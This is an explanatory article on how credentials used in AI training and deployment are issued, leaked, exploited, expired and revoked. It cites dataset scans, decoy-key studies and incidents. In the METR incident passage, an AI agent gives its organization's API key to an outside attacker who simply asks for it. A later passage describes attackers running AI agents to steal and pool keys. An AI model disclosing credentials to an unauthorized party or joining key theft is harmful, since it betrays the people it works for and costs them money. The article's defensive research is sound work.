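# Expiry and revocation of credentials in AI development and deployment

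## Credentials and where AI development uses them

In computing, a credential is data that a person or program presents to prove who it is or what it may do. Passwords are the most familiar kind, but programs chiefly use keys, tokens and certificates to identify themselves to each other without human involvement. AI laboratories rely heavily on these. A training cluster, which is a large group of linked machines, must present credentials to access its training data, the store that keeps the resulting model, and several services run by outside companies. Anyone who copies a credential can often do what its owner could do until it expires or is revoked. Expiry happens on a date the issuer set when creating the credential, while revocation means that someone cancels it before then.

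### Authentication, authorization and the three parties

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines what that party may do. The *Glossary* in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) digital identity guidelines defines authentication as proof that a claimant possesses and controls something tied to an account, such as a password or a security device. Authorization is a decision to grant access, which a computer normally makes by evaluating the claimant's attributes. For example, a model store can authenticate a researcher but deny her permission to overwrite another team's model.

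Engineers can usually tell from the error code whether a token is invalid or lacks permission. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines reply codes that many web services follow. An expired or revoked token gets a 401, and the program may request a new token and try again. A valid token that does not cover the request gets a 403, and a new token with the same permissions would also fail. However, a revoked token can also get a 403. Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, a manual for organizations that keep models on the company's public store, specifies a 403 for a token that an organization has revoked, because the revocation blocks access only to that organization and the token still works elsewhere.

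Every credential involves an issuer that creates it, a holder that keeps and presents it, and a verifying service that checks it and then serves or refuses the request. One company often fills two of these roles. For example, W&B (Weights & Biases) both issues and checks the keys to its experiment tracker, a service that records and plots the progress of training runs. With certificates, separate organizations usually fill the roles. NIST uses "credential" more narrowly, for the issuer's record that ties an identity to something the holder controls. Engineers use it for the key or token itself, and this wider sense is the practical one because thieves take keys and tokens.

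### The main kinds

An API key is a long random string that a program sends with every request to a service's programming interface, or API. Anthropic's *Authentication*, the guide for customers who call the Claude models from their own software, describes the company's API keys as static secrets. A session token serves a similar purpose for people. The service gives it to a browser or command-line tool after a person signs in, so that the person does not have to sign in again for every request.

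Other credentials use a pair of mathematically linked keys. The holder makes digital signatures with the private key; anyone who has the public key can verify a signature but cannot produce one. An SSH key is a pair used to log in to remote machines. The engineer keeps the private key, and an administrator copies the public key onto each machine. Cloud providers also use key pairs for service accounts, which belong to programs rather than people. Google Cloud can generate a pair and give the customer the private key, called the service-account key, as a file. The program uses this key to sign a short statement, sends the statement to Google and receives an access token, which lasts an hour by default. The service-account key does not expire unless the customer sets an expiry date. Google Cloud says it chose this default to avoid interrupting customers' operations.

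Signed tokens usually use the JSON Web Token (JWT) format, a short record of who issued the token, whom it identifies, which service should accept it and when it expires, with the issuer's signature attached. A service that has the issuer's public key can check the signature and dates by itself, and a token checked this way is called self-contained. A certificate is also a signed document. It ties a name to a public key, and its holder has to prove possession of the matching private key. A signed storage link is a web address that includes a signature and an end time. It lets anyone who has the address open one file in a storage bucket (a named container in cloud storage) until that time. The issuer signs tokens and certificates with a private key called the signing key, and a thief who obtains it can forge credentials.

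### Bearer and bound, lifetime and scope

Anyone who holds a copy of a bearer credential can use it in the same ways as any other holder, which is how Jones and Hardt define a bearer token. API keys and session tokens normally work this way. So do signed storage links, which Amazon Web Services' *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* compares to bearer tokens for the same reason.

A bound credential works only if the holder proves it has a particular private key or device. Commonly, the service sends a random value as a challenge, the holder signs it with the private key, and the service verifies the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper who records the exchange cannot sign the next challenge.

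Binding protects a credential only as well as the holder protects the private key. An SSH key or service-account key stored in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as a password, and a thief who copies it can sign anything the owner could. Google Cloud therefore recommends that customers who cannot avoid service-account keys generate them inside a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without revealing the key. Even then, the access token that the program receives in return may be a bearer credential. OpenAI reduces this risk for customers who identify their programs by certificate by requiring the program to send its access token to a dedicated API address along with an accepted client certificate. For systems without such a check, *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, advises shorter lifetimes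 and tighter limits on where a token works.

A credential's lifetime is how long it is valid, and its scope is what it permits. A short-lived credential expires within minutes or hours, at most about a day. A long-lived one is valid for months or years, or has no end date. Lifetime and scope are independent, so a one-hour token may carry full administrative rights, and a key with no end date may only allow reading a single model.

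Hugging Face's store uses two kinds of token. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes the ordinary kind, which can be read, write or fine-grained, the last limited to chosen models or other resources. The owner can revoke an ordinary token by deleting or refreshing it, and the page mentions no expiry date. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) introduced ready-made permission sets, from "Read-Only" to "Full Access", which change a token's scope but not its lifetime. To transfer files, a program exchanges the ordinary token for a second one. According to Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization*, this second token expires and works only for one repository and one version or branch within it. A thief who takes the second token can therefore reach a small part of the store for a limited time, while a thief who takes the ordinary token can keep requesting second tokens,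 within the owner's permissions, for as long as the ordinary token remains valid.

### A training run on 1,000 machines

Suppose a laboratory trains one model on 1,000 machines for 30 days. The run reads its data from a storage bucket, writes checkpoints (snapshots of the model in progress) to a model store, and reports to an experiment tracker. The laboratory then serves the model to customers through an API. The table lists the credentials roughly in the order the laboratory needs them. Where the table names a provider, the lifetime comes from that provider's documentation.

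| Credential | Holder | Service that checks it | Usual lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH key | Engineer | Login service on each machine | No end date in the key itself |
| Platform token | Training program on each machine | Cluster software, or the cloud's token service | 5 minutes and 365 days in two specimens from Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho |
| Cloud access token or temporary role credentials | Training program on each machine | Storage bucket | Google Cloud: 1 hour. AWS: 1 hour for a role session, up to about 6 for a machine's own credentials |
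| Service-account key, if the laboratory uses one | A file on each machine | The cloud's token service | Google Cloud: no end date |
| Signed storage link | Data-loading program or outside contractor | Storage bucket | AWS: up to 12 hours from the web console, up to 7 days from its programming tools |
| Model-store token | Machines that save checkpoints | Model store | Hugging Face: until the owner deletes or refreshes it |
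| Tracker API key | Machines that report progress | Experiment tracker | W&B: until someone deletes it |
| Server certificate | Serving system | Customers' software | Weeks or months |
| Customer's API key | Customer's program | Model API | Anthropic: 3 hours to 30 days, a custom period or no end date, as the customer chooses |
| Customer's exchanged token | Customer's program | Model API | OpenAI: 1 hour in the documented example |

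After the engineer logs in and submits the job, the cluster software starts the training program on every machine and gives each copy a platform token. This token is a workload identity, which the platform certifies and the program exchanges for short-lived credentials, so nobody has to place a secret on the machine beforehand. The two examples in the table show that platform tokens are not always short-lived themselves. One follows SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying programs, and expires 300 seconds after issue. The other comes from Kubernetes, a common cluster manager, and expires 365 days after issue, although it also contains a timestamp labelled "warnafter" that falls only about an hour after issue.

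The program uses its platform token to get access to the bucket and read from it. Over 30 days, a program with one-hour tokens needs about 720 of them, and 1,000 machines need about 720,000. Cloud software normally renews these tokens automatically. Signed links need more care because an AWS link stops working when the credential that signed it stops being valid, even if the link's own expiry date is later. For example, a seven-day link signed during a one-hour role session works for at most an hour. AWS checks the time when a request arrives, so a large download that starts before the deadline can continue past it, but a download that breaks off and restarts after the deadline fails.

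Checkpoints and progress reports go to a model store and a tracker that belong to other companies. In the simplest arrangement, the laboratory creates one token for the store and one API key for the tracker, and puts both in the configuration from which all 1,000 machines start. At any moment the cluster then holds 1,000 platform tokens, 1,000 cloud tokens and 1,000 copies of each outside credential. That makes 4,000 items to protect, of which 2,002 are distinct. The copies are the greater worry. A stolen cloud token works for an hour at most, but the tracker key is shared by every machine in the run and still works after the run has finished.

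How long a credential lasts depends largely on who issues it. Credentials that a laboratory's own cloud issues to running programs tend to last hours, while those from outside services tend to last until someone removes them. Outside services have begun to offer alternatives to long-lived keys. W&B still supports service accounts with long-lived API keys, but it now also accepts external service accounts that sign in with JWTs from the customer's own identity provider, and it checks when those JWTs expire. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog*, automated build systems have been able to publish models without a stored token since June 2026. A laboratory has to set up these alternatives, however, whereas a static key works as soon as someone pastes it in.

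### Why AI work multiplies credentials

Researchers also do less orderly work around the training run, often in notebooks, which are interactive documents that mix code with its results. Each notebook that loads a private model or dataset needs a token. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each use, such as a local machine, a notebook or a model server, so that the owner can revoke one without affecting the others. The advice is sound, but researchers who follow it hold more tokens. Convenience features add to the number. For example, marimo, whose platform hosts notebooks, creates a 30-day token by default when a user logs in from the command line.

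Shared clusters put many people's credentials on the same disks. Aikido (2026), a security company, reported that versions 0.10.0 to 1.15.0 of Hugging Face's client software saved tokens in files that other users of the machine could often read. This hardly matters on a laptop with one user, but on a cluster where dozens of researchers share a file system, it could let all the others use one person's tokens. Guidance differs on how a program should receive its credentials. W&B tells users to pass API keys through environment variables, settings that a program reads when it starts, mainly to keep the keys out of source code. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho forbid that method for workload credentials in production wherever the platform offers another, because logging and debugging tools often record environment variables and send them elsewhere.

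Staff turnover also creates a need for credentials that aren't tied to individual employees. Anthropic's personal API keys act as the person who created them and stop working when that person leaves the organization. This is good for security but makes the keys poorly suited to unattended jobs. Older-style keys belong to a workspace and keep working after their creator leaves. Anthropic advises companies to give shared and automated work its own service account, and Hugging Face introduced service accounts for large organizations in June 2026 for the same purpose. No individual remembers the credentials for these accounts or notices when they are gone.

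Some credential holders work outside the laboratory. Developers give METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, access to unreleased models. METR requires staff to use hardware-backed sign-in, restricts most services to devices it has approved, and checks a token on every request to a model. The developer's exposure depends partly on how well METR runs these controls.

AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with software tools, now hold credentials too. An agent needs permission to read a company's files or start jobs in its cloud account, and the quick way to grant it is to give the agent a key. Marimo issues separate tokens for agents that connect through MCP, a common protocol between models and tools, and its general programming interface rejects those tokens. Anthropic's *Federated cloud access* describes how Claude Tag, an agent product still in public beta,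 identifies itself to a customer's systems with a short-lived signed token, so that Claude stores no credential for them.

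## How credentials leak, how many still work, and what they permit

A credential leaks when a copy reaches someone the owner did not intend to have it. People leave copies of bearer credentials in source code, shared files and conversations with chatbots, so a leak rarely involves breaking cryptography. Some researchers measure leaks by searching public data for keys and testing whether they still work. Others plant decoy keys and record who tries them.

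### Where the copies turn up

A programmer may type a key directly into a script and later publish the script. Deleting the key afterwards is not enough, because Git, the usual system for tracking versions of code, keeps the old versions. GitHub's *Secret leakage risks* therefore advises the owner to revoke and replace the key as well. Keys can also leak through Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run and sometimes include a configuration file whose keys the builder forgot to remove. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) cites an earlier analysis in which researchers found secrets in 8.5% of over 300,000 images.

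Credentials also leak through chat logs, which are a newer route. Researchers publish real chatbot conversations as training data, including whatever users pasted into them. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey describes a working AWS key, connected to a Brazilian lending company, that someone had pasted into a chatbot along with some code. The conversation became part of the public dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M, which others republished about 18 times.

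Thieves also take credentials that were never public. Infostealers are malicious programs that copy saved passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer, and criminals sell this data in bundles called logs. A stolen session token is especially useful because it lets the thief in without the password or the second sign-in step. Companies that store keys for many customers are another target, since one break-in can yield all the keys.

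### Live keys in public training data

Ayrey works at Truffle Security, which makes the scanning program TruffleHog. In 2026 the company copied every public dataset on Hugging Face, including all branches, converted tables and archives into searchable text, and ran TruffleHog on the result. When the program found a string that looked like a credential, it checked with the issuing service whether the credential worked. The copy contained 7.6 petabytes in 186.9 million files, from about 815,000 dataset repositories. The scan finished cleanly on about 670,000 of them, so it may have missed some credentials.

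The company found 221,303 distinct live credentials in 6,003 datasets. Fewer than 1% of repositories contained any, but a few large collections had many. The Stack, a widely copied collection of public source code, and its derivatives together held 51,571 live keys. Dolma, a family of text collections that the research institute AllenAI publishes for training open models, held 28,110. The table lists the kinds of credentials that matter most to AI developers.

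| Kind of credential | Live and unique | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Keys to AI providers | 11,496 | Running models on the owner's account |
| Database logins | 8,594 | Connecting to databases hosted online |
| Google service-account keys | 8,557 | Access to 3,811 cloud projects; 1,926 were administrator keys with database access |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | 907 could list the owner's storage buckets |
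| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | 237 could write; 70 could administer an organization |
| GitHub personal tokens | 349 | 223 could change code in the owner's repositories |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Uploading software images |

These seven kinds make up about 15% of the 221,303 credentials, and many of the rest have nothing to do with AI. The most widely copied credential was a key to Infura, a service for programs that use blockchains. Someone pasted it into a chatbot once, the conversation became part of a research dataset, and the key ended up in 1,131 datasets.

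Copying on this scale is common. About 44% of the live credentials appeared in more than one dataset, and 19,380 appeared in ten or more, mostly because people build new datasets by filtering and recombining old ones. The owner of a key has no practical way to delete every copy, but revoking the key once makes them all useless because they are the same string. Ayrey explains this correctly later in the post, but at one point writes, misleadingly, that revoking the Infura key would do nothing about the other 1,130 copies.

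The company traced most of the Hugging Face tokens. About 700 had leaked elsewhere and entered the datasets when someone collected public text. In 63 cases, owners had accidentally uploaded their own tokens, often in a notebook or a backup. Hugging Face scans public uploads, emails the uploader when it finds a working secret, and automatically revokes some of its own tokens. Ayrey thinks many keys stayed valid because the people who received these warnings did not act on them.

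### Other counts, and how long leaked keys last

According to SecurityWeek's *Major Organizations Using ‘Hugging Face’ AI Tools Put at Risk*, the AI security start-up Lasso found 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens in a November 2023 search of code on Hugging Face and GitHub. They gave access to the accounts of 723 organizations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and 655 of the tokens had write access. Truffle Security counted 787, but it searched only the datasets on one site, whereas Lasso searched code repositories on two. The lower count therefore does not show that researchers have become more careful.

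In 2025, the cloud security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to the 50 leading AI companies on a Forbes list and found verified secrets from 65% of them, according to the University of Hong Kong's summary, *Leading AI companies keep leaking their own information on GitHub* (2025). Wiz checked places that most scans skip, such as deleted copies of repositories and developers' own code snippets. Because the figure is a share of companies, a firm that leaked one minor token counts the same as one that leaked the key to its model store.

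The best evidence on how long leaked keys keep working comes from GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, and each year it retests the ones it confirmed as valid in earlier years. Nearly 70% of the credentials it confirmed in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian also reports that 66% of credentials leaked in 2023, 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025 were still valid.

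These figures suggest that owners who do not revoke a leaked key early usually leave it active for years. About 23% of the 2025 keys had already stopped working, compared with only 36% of the 2022 keys, which had had three more years to be revoked. This comparison is rough because the groups may differ in other ways, but the two tests of the 2022 group also support it, since only about 6 in every 100 of the original keys stopped working during 2025. The percentages exclude keys that owners revoked before GitGuardian could confirm them, so they overstate how many of all leaked keys still work.

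The retest covers credentials of every kind, and few of those from 2022 can have been keys to AI models. Such keys have since become common. GitGuardian detected 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024, according to Briefly's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*. This figure counts leaked secrets whether or not they still work. Searches of public code probably miss some of the secrets in companies' code. The same summary reports that 32.2% of companies' internal repositories contained a secret written into the code, compared with 5.6% of public ones, so a thief who gets into a company's private code can expect to find more keys there.

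Okta, which sells sign-in and identity products, analyzed a batch of infostealer logs from 5,871 infected computers. A seller had released the logs free on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026. For each AI company, Okta counted the session tokens whose expiry date had not yet passed. It found 164 of 561 for Anthropic (29%), 16 of 32 for the code editor Cursor (50%), and 9,213 of 9,829 for Google (94%). Google uses one sign-in for all its services, so most of the people with Google tokens in the logs may never have used its AI models. The difference between Anthropic and Google is probably partly due to how long each company lets a session last.

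An expiry date is weaker evidence than a test, so some of the tokens that Okta counted as unexpired may no longer have worked, for example because the user had signed out or the company had noticed the theft. For API keys, Okta used TruffleHog, which found 24 still-valid keys for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter. Session tokens for AI services were therefore far more common than API keys on ordinary people's computers.

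### What a "live" check proves

A scanner reports a key as live if the issuing service accepted it at the time of the test. The test is usually a harmless request, which for AWS keys returns the name of the account. This shows that the key can authenticate but reveals little about what it is authorized to do. Only 907 of the 3,343 live AWS keys in the Hugging Face datasets could list storage buckets.

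A live key may also lead to nothing valuable. Truffle Security measured the databases that the leaked logins in its study opened, using only the size statistics that the services report. Half of the MongoDB databases held 2.8 megabytes or less, and many had names that suggested tutorials and hobby projects. Yet 89 held more than a gigabyte, and the largest held 617.7 gigabytes. A check that finds a key live shows only that a thief who found the key could have used it that day, not that a thief had found it.

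Scanners also miss working credentials. According to GitGuardian, issuers offer no automatic way to check the validity of about 46% of critical secrets. A typical example is a database password that works only inside a company's network. A count of verified keys therefore leaves out many that could do serious damage.

Most of these figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Truffle Security and GitGuardian sell tools for finding secrets, Wiz and Lasso sell other security products, and Okta sells protection for sign-ins. The basic counts are still fairly trustworthy, because a key either works or it doesn't. The estimates of harm are less reliable. Ayrey, for example, calculates that thieves could run up at least $920,000 a year on the 742 OpenAI keys and 26 Anthropic keys in the datasets if they used each key up to the $100 monthly limit for new customers. This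 assumes that every account has enough money to reach the limit and that no owner notices for a year. But the estimate could also be too low. Established customers have limits of up to $200,000 a month, so a handful of their keys could cost more than the whole estimate.

### How soon thieves try a leaked key

In a study described by Help Net Security, Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 Docker images of nginx, a common web server, on eight public registries over four months. They put decoy keys for AWS, OpenAI and Anthropic in each image and did not advertise the images anywhere.

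They put the first 100 images on Docker Hub, the best-known registry. Half of the AWS keys were first used within 51 seconds of publication and all of them within 15 minutes, with the fastest use coming in less than eight seconds. Automated programs were evidently monitoring the registry's list of new images and downloading only the parts likely to contain keys. Docker Hub's download counter runs five to six minutes behind, so an owner watching it would usually see the first download only after a thief had tried the key.

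Thieves treated the keys to AI models differently, making a few small requests soon after publication, apparently to check that the keys worked. They then left the OpenAI keys alone for several weeks. About a month after the last upload, someone used a single OpenAI key to send 143 requests in under 24 hours, which used over 18 million input tokens (the pieces of text by which AI companies charge) and emptied the account. The researchers guess that the thieves had resold the key and that the buyer took some time to use it. Thieves drained the Claude keys sooner, in one day after an update to the images on day 8.

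An experiment from 2024 shows the same delay. Permiso, a cloud security company, deliberately leaked on GitHub an AWS key for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* reports that people tried the key within minutes, but the heavy use came about 40 days later, with more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Most of the prompts were for sexual role-play, which suggested the thieves were running a paid chatbot at Permiso's expense.

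Other thieves try stolen credentials on AI models immediately. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small group of decoy servers that offered files containing fake cloud credentials. Over six days in August and September 2026, someone using six rented Google machines took 53 sets of AWS credentials from the servers and tried each set on the cheapest model in Bedrock within ten seconds of taking it.

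An owner who leaks a key in public therefore has almost no chance of revoking it before someone tries it. The owner may still have time to prevent most of the loss, because the expensive use often comes weeks later. For the same reason, a normal bill in the week after a leak is poor evidence that nobody has the key. Narrow permissions also helped. In their second round, Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis restricted what some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys could do, and nobody used those keys to run a model.

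### Decoy keys inside AI prompts

Programs now send credentials to AI companies in prompts, often without anyone deciding that they should. An agent that reads a project's files to answer a question may send the model a configuration file, including any keys it contains. HD Moore of Dragos, an industrial security company, investigated where such text goes. His *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026) reports breaches at three AI providers, theft of prompts, and privacy settings that providers ignored.

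From July to November 2026 the Dragos team sent about two million prompts to AI services. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* explains that each prompt contained a web address, a fake login and a working AWS key to an empty account, none of which existed anywhere else. If someone opened the address or tried the key, the team knew which prompt had leaked and which route it had taken. Routes matter because many customers buy access to models through a router, a company that offers a single connection and passes each request to one of many hosts, often the cheapest. The team mapped about 2,000 routes, and hundreds of them included a system it could not identify.

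In the worst of the three breaches, thieves took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tested some within hours and then made tens of thousands of requests with them, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. They searched the accounts for stored files and tried to give themselves further access. None of the three providers knew of the problem until Dragos told them. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* dates the earliest breach to mid-July and adds that people were still trying planted keys and links in November. Real customers' prompts had passed through the same systems, so the thieves almost certainly copied those too.

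The team also found leaks that involved no break-in. Some resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Someone opened links from some prompts several days later, even though those prompts carried a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop a provider from storing them. OpenRouter, one of the routers, has since dropped three of its hosts, but neither it nor Dragos has named them.

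About 200 keys were stolen across two million prompts, or one per 10,000 prompts, but this rate does not measure any one customer's risk because the thefts came from particular hosts. A customer who always used a breached host could have lost every key they sent, while one who bought directly from a model's developer might never have sent anything through that host. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* likewise notes that the study does not show that all AI providers disclose conversations. The method also undercounts thefts, since a thief who copies a key and never tries it leaves no trace.

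### Theft of models and data

The harm from a stolen credential depends on what it gives access to. In an account of two security incidents, METR (2026) says it ranks keys for public models fairly low in sensitivity. It more strictly protects keys that give access to an unreleased model, a model without its usual safeguards, or a model's hidden reasoning. A thief with a key to an unreleased model could use the model without obtaining a copy of it. In May 2026, METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly for access to frontier models. It found no evidence that they had reached any non-public data.

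Stealing a model means copying its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. On a hosting site such as Hugging Face, anyone with a token that can read a private repository can download the weights stored there. Lasso showed in 2023 that the tokens it had found could be used to steal private models this way, but it did not report that anyone had done so. SecurityWeek notes that Hugging Face retired an older type of token during Lasso's investigation, after which those tokens could mostly no longer change repositories but could still read them.

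Truffle Security found one credential in the Hugging Face datasets that gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal information, covering about 3.7% of the world's population by the company's estimate. Other keys gave access to 51.7 terabytes in AWS buckets whose owners had blocked public access. The company says it looked only at sizes and settings, not the contents. It is unknown whether anyone else had already read them. Ayrey mentions that stolen keys did play a part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

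### Tampering through write tokens

A thief with a write token can replace the files of a model or dataset under the owner's name. People who later download the files get the altered version and have little reason to suspect it, because it comes from an account they trust. Some of the tokens that Lasso found gave full access to organizations whose models had millions of downloads. A laboratory might also train a new model on altered data before anyone notices.

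Only 63 of the Hugging Face tokens in Truffle Security's scan came from the owners' own uploads, but these are among the most worrying because they are usually the tokens people use to publish. Ayrey found one in an AI infrastructure start-up's own dataset that belonged to the company's head of product. Another belonged to an administrator of several organizations that publish training data. Researchers at two AI laboratories had also left their companies' upload tokens in datasets.

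Tokens for code repositories can do similar damage. One live GitHub token belonged to the founder of a widely used registry of MCP tools, and the founder's account was connected to the protocol's official organization. Major AI coding tools use software from that organization's repositories.

Neither Lasso nor Truffle Security reported that anyone had tampered with a model or dataset. Their tests could not have shown whether anyone had, because they established only what the tokens permitted. Tampering is also harder to notice than theft of computing, which shows up on a bill.

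### Stolen computing

People were already sharing stolen keys to AI models in 2023. Vice's *People Are Pirating GPT-4 By Scraping Exposed API Keys* reported that one person had collected OpenAI keys from projects on Replit, a website for writing code, and was giving others free access to GPT-4. The person claimed to have found over 1,000 working keys after looking at half the results. One of the stolen accounts had a spending limit of $150,000.

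An attacker stole far more than that from METR in March 2026. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine, using an application with a flaw that silently switched off its login page. The machine held an API key to METR's account for public models. The attacker found the machine, asked one of the agents for the key and received it. The machine was open to the internet for several days, but the attacker kept using METR's credits for about three weeks, until METR noticed and revoked the access. The credits would have cost about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 for each day of use, but the model's developer had given them to METR for free.

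METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed the misuse for three weeks. It regularly runs large evaluations, so heavy use did not look unusual, and its staff were used to strange errors from the models' APIs. Its usage dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the developer had rejected for exceeding its limits. The credits were free, so there was no bill to attract attention, and at the time METR had no way to put a spending limit on such a key. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, started monitoring for unusual use of keys, and shortened the lifetimes of its credentials. It found no sign that the attacker had obtained anything beyond this key.

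The attack on OpenCode shows the risk of one company holding keys for many others. OpenCode makes a popular AI agent for programmers. Its Console service lets a team store its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in one place, so that team members can use the models without seeing the keys. On October 16, 2026, attackers got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The company told affected users the next day that their stored keys might have leaked, and said that the attack had affected 1.4% of Console users, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*. OpenCode has not explained how the attackers got in (Global Security Mag, 2026).

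Users reported unexpected charges of hundreds of dollars, and in several cases more than $1,000. OpenCode could not revoke the keys because other companies had issued them, so it alerted those providers and advised users to cancel and replace their keys with each one. UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users* reports that Anthropic and Google blocked keys they considered compromised, and that OpenAI returned the credits its customers had lost. OpenCode called the incident a distillation attack, meaning that the thieves wanted to train another model on the models' answers. Some outside experts doubt this, and nobody has shown publicly what the thieves did with the output.

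Attackers can also use stolen computing to steal more credentials. Amazon found that from October 3 to November 5, 2026, attackers had AI agents search the internet for poorly protected AI applications and copy the keys stored in them. The agents checked each key and added the working ones to a shared pool, which paid for the models the agents ran on. Amazon cautioned that the attackers did not necessarily break into every target on their lists, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

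### Old Google keys that gained access to Gemini

Thousands of Google customers put their API keys on public web pages, where any visitor could read them, because Google had told them to. Google Cloud uses API keys of the same format for many services. For years its documentation said that keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret, since their main purpose was to identify which customer's project to bill.

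The Gemini API accepts the same keys as older Google services such as Maps. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes how this can make an old key dangerous. A company creates a key for a map on its website and does not restrict which services the key may use. Years later, one of its developers switches on Gemini in the same Google Cloud project for an experiment. The key on the website now works for Gemini too, and Google sends no warning. Anyone who copies it from the page can run models at the company's expense, use up its quota, and read files the company has uploaded to Gemini.

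Leon, who also works at Truffle Security, searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. A key counted if Gemini returned its list of available models, so the total measures how many keys had access to Gemini, not how many exposed private files. Some belonged to banks, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, agrees in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that the order of events is what matters, because the keys were harmless when developers published them and became sensitive later.

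When Truffle Security reported the behavior on November 21, 2025, Google at first treated it as intended. Google changed its view within two weeks, after seeing examples from its own websites. By December 12 it had begun to block the exposed keys from Gemini. It later classified the problem as a privilege escalation, meaning that a credential gained permissions it should not have had. Google also plans to limit new keys from its AI Studio service to Gemini by default, and to notify customers whose keys it finds in public.

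Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that a small company in Mexico received a bill of about $82,314 in February 2026 after someone misused its Google Cloud key to access Gemini for roughly two days. The company normally spent about $180 a month. Leon advises Google Cloud customers to check their oldest keys first, since those are the most likely to be on a public page.

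## Expiry: what a time limit on a credential achieves

The verifying service checks a credential's expiry time against its own clock at each request and refuses the credential once that time has passed. A stolen credential therefore stops working even if the owner does not notice the theft or respond to it. Most of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian confirmed in 2022 still worked in January 2026, and a one-year limit would have disabled all of them. In other cases the benefit depends on how quickly the owner discovers the theft and on what the thief wants.

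### Expiry, timeouts and forced re-login

Services also limit how long a person stays signed in, and these limits are easy to confuse with expiry. An inactivity timeout, or idle timeout, ends a session when the user has done nothing for a set period, and every new request restarts the clock. An overall timeout ends the session a fixed time after the user last signed in, however active the user has been. After either timeout, the user must log in again with a password, security key or other proof of identity.

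*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) sets time limits on sessions for people who sign in to US government systems, based on how sure the service needs to be of the person's identity. At the lowest of three levels, the overall timeout should be no more than 30 days, and an inactivity timeout is optional. At the middle level, the recommended timeouts are 24 hours overall and one hour of inactivity. If a session at this level times out from inactivity within the 24 hours, the person may resume it with only a password or a fingerprint. At the highest level, the person must log in fully again at least every 12 hours, and the recommended inactivity timeout is 15 minutes.

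An inactivity timeout protects an unattended laptop, but it hardly hinders a thief who has copied the session token. A script that sends one harmless request every ten minutes will keep a session with a 15-minute limit open until something else ends it. The owner's activity also keeps the session open for the thief. An overall timeout stops the thief, because signing in again requires a password or security key that the thief doesn't have. It limits a stolen session token much as expiry limits a stolen API key.

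A program cannot touch a security key to log in again, so the first forced re-login would stop a 30-day training run. Issuers therefore give programs credentials that expire and let software renew them. The main decision is then how long each credential should last.

### The expected exposure window

A simple model shows what a given lifetime achieves. Suppose a credential is valid for a period L, and a thief copies it at a random moment in that period. The thief loses access when the credential expires or the owner revokes it, whichever comes first. The model assumes that the owner revokes the credential as soon as they discover the theft, and that the detection delay is exponentially distributed with mean T, so an undiscovered theft has the same chance of being discovered each day, however long ago it happened.

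The thief still has access x days after the theft only if neither event has happened. The probability that the credential has not yet expired is 1 − x/L, because the theft came at a random moment. The probability that the owner has not yet noticed is e^(−x/T). Multiplying the two and adding up the result over all values of x from 0 to L gives the expected exposure window:

∫₀ᴸ (1 − x/L) e^(−x/T) dx = T − (T²/L)(1 − e^(−L/T))

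The right-hand side can be written as T × (1 − p), where p = (T/L)(1 − e^(−L/T)) is the probability that the credential expires before the owner discovers the theft. Without an expiry date, the average window is T, so expiry shortens it by a fraction p.

The table gives the expected window for three detection delays. The middle delay, 21 days, is about how long METR took to notice that someone was using its stolen key.

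| Lifetime (L) | T = 1 day | T = 21 days | T = 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No end date | 1 day | 21 days | 1 year |
| 1 year | 23.9 hours | 19.8 days | 134 days |
| 90 days | 23.7 hours | 16.2 days | 42 days |
| 7 days | 20.6 hours | 3.1 days | 3.5 days |
| 1 day | 9 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |

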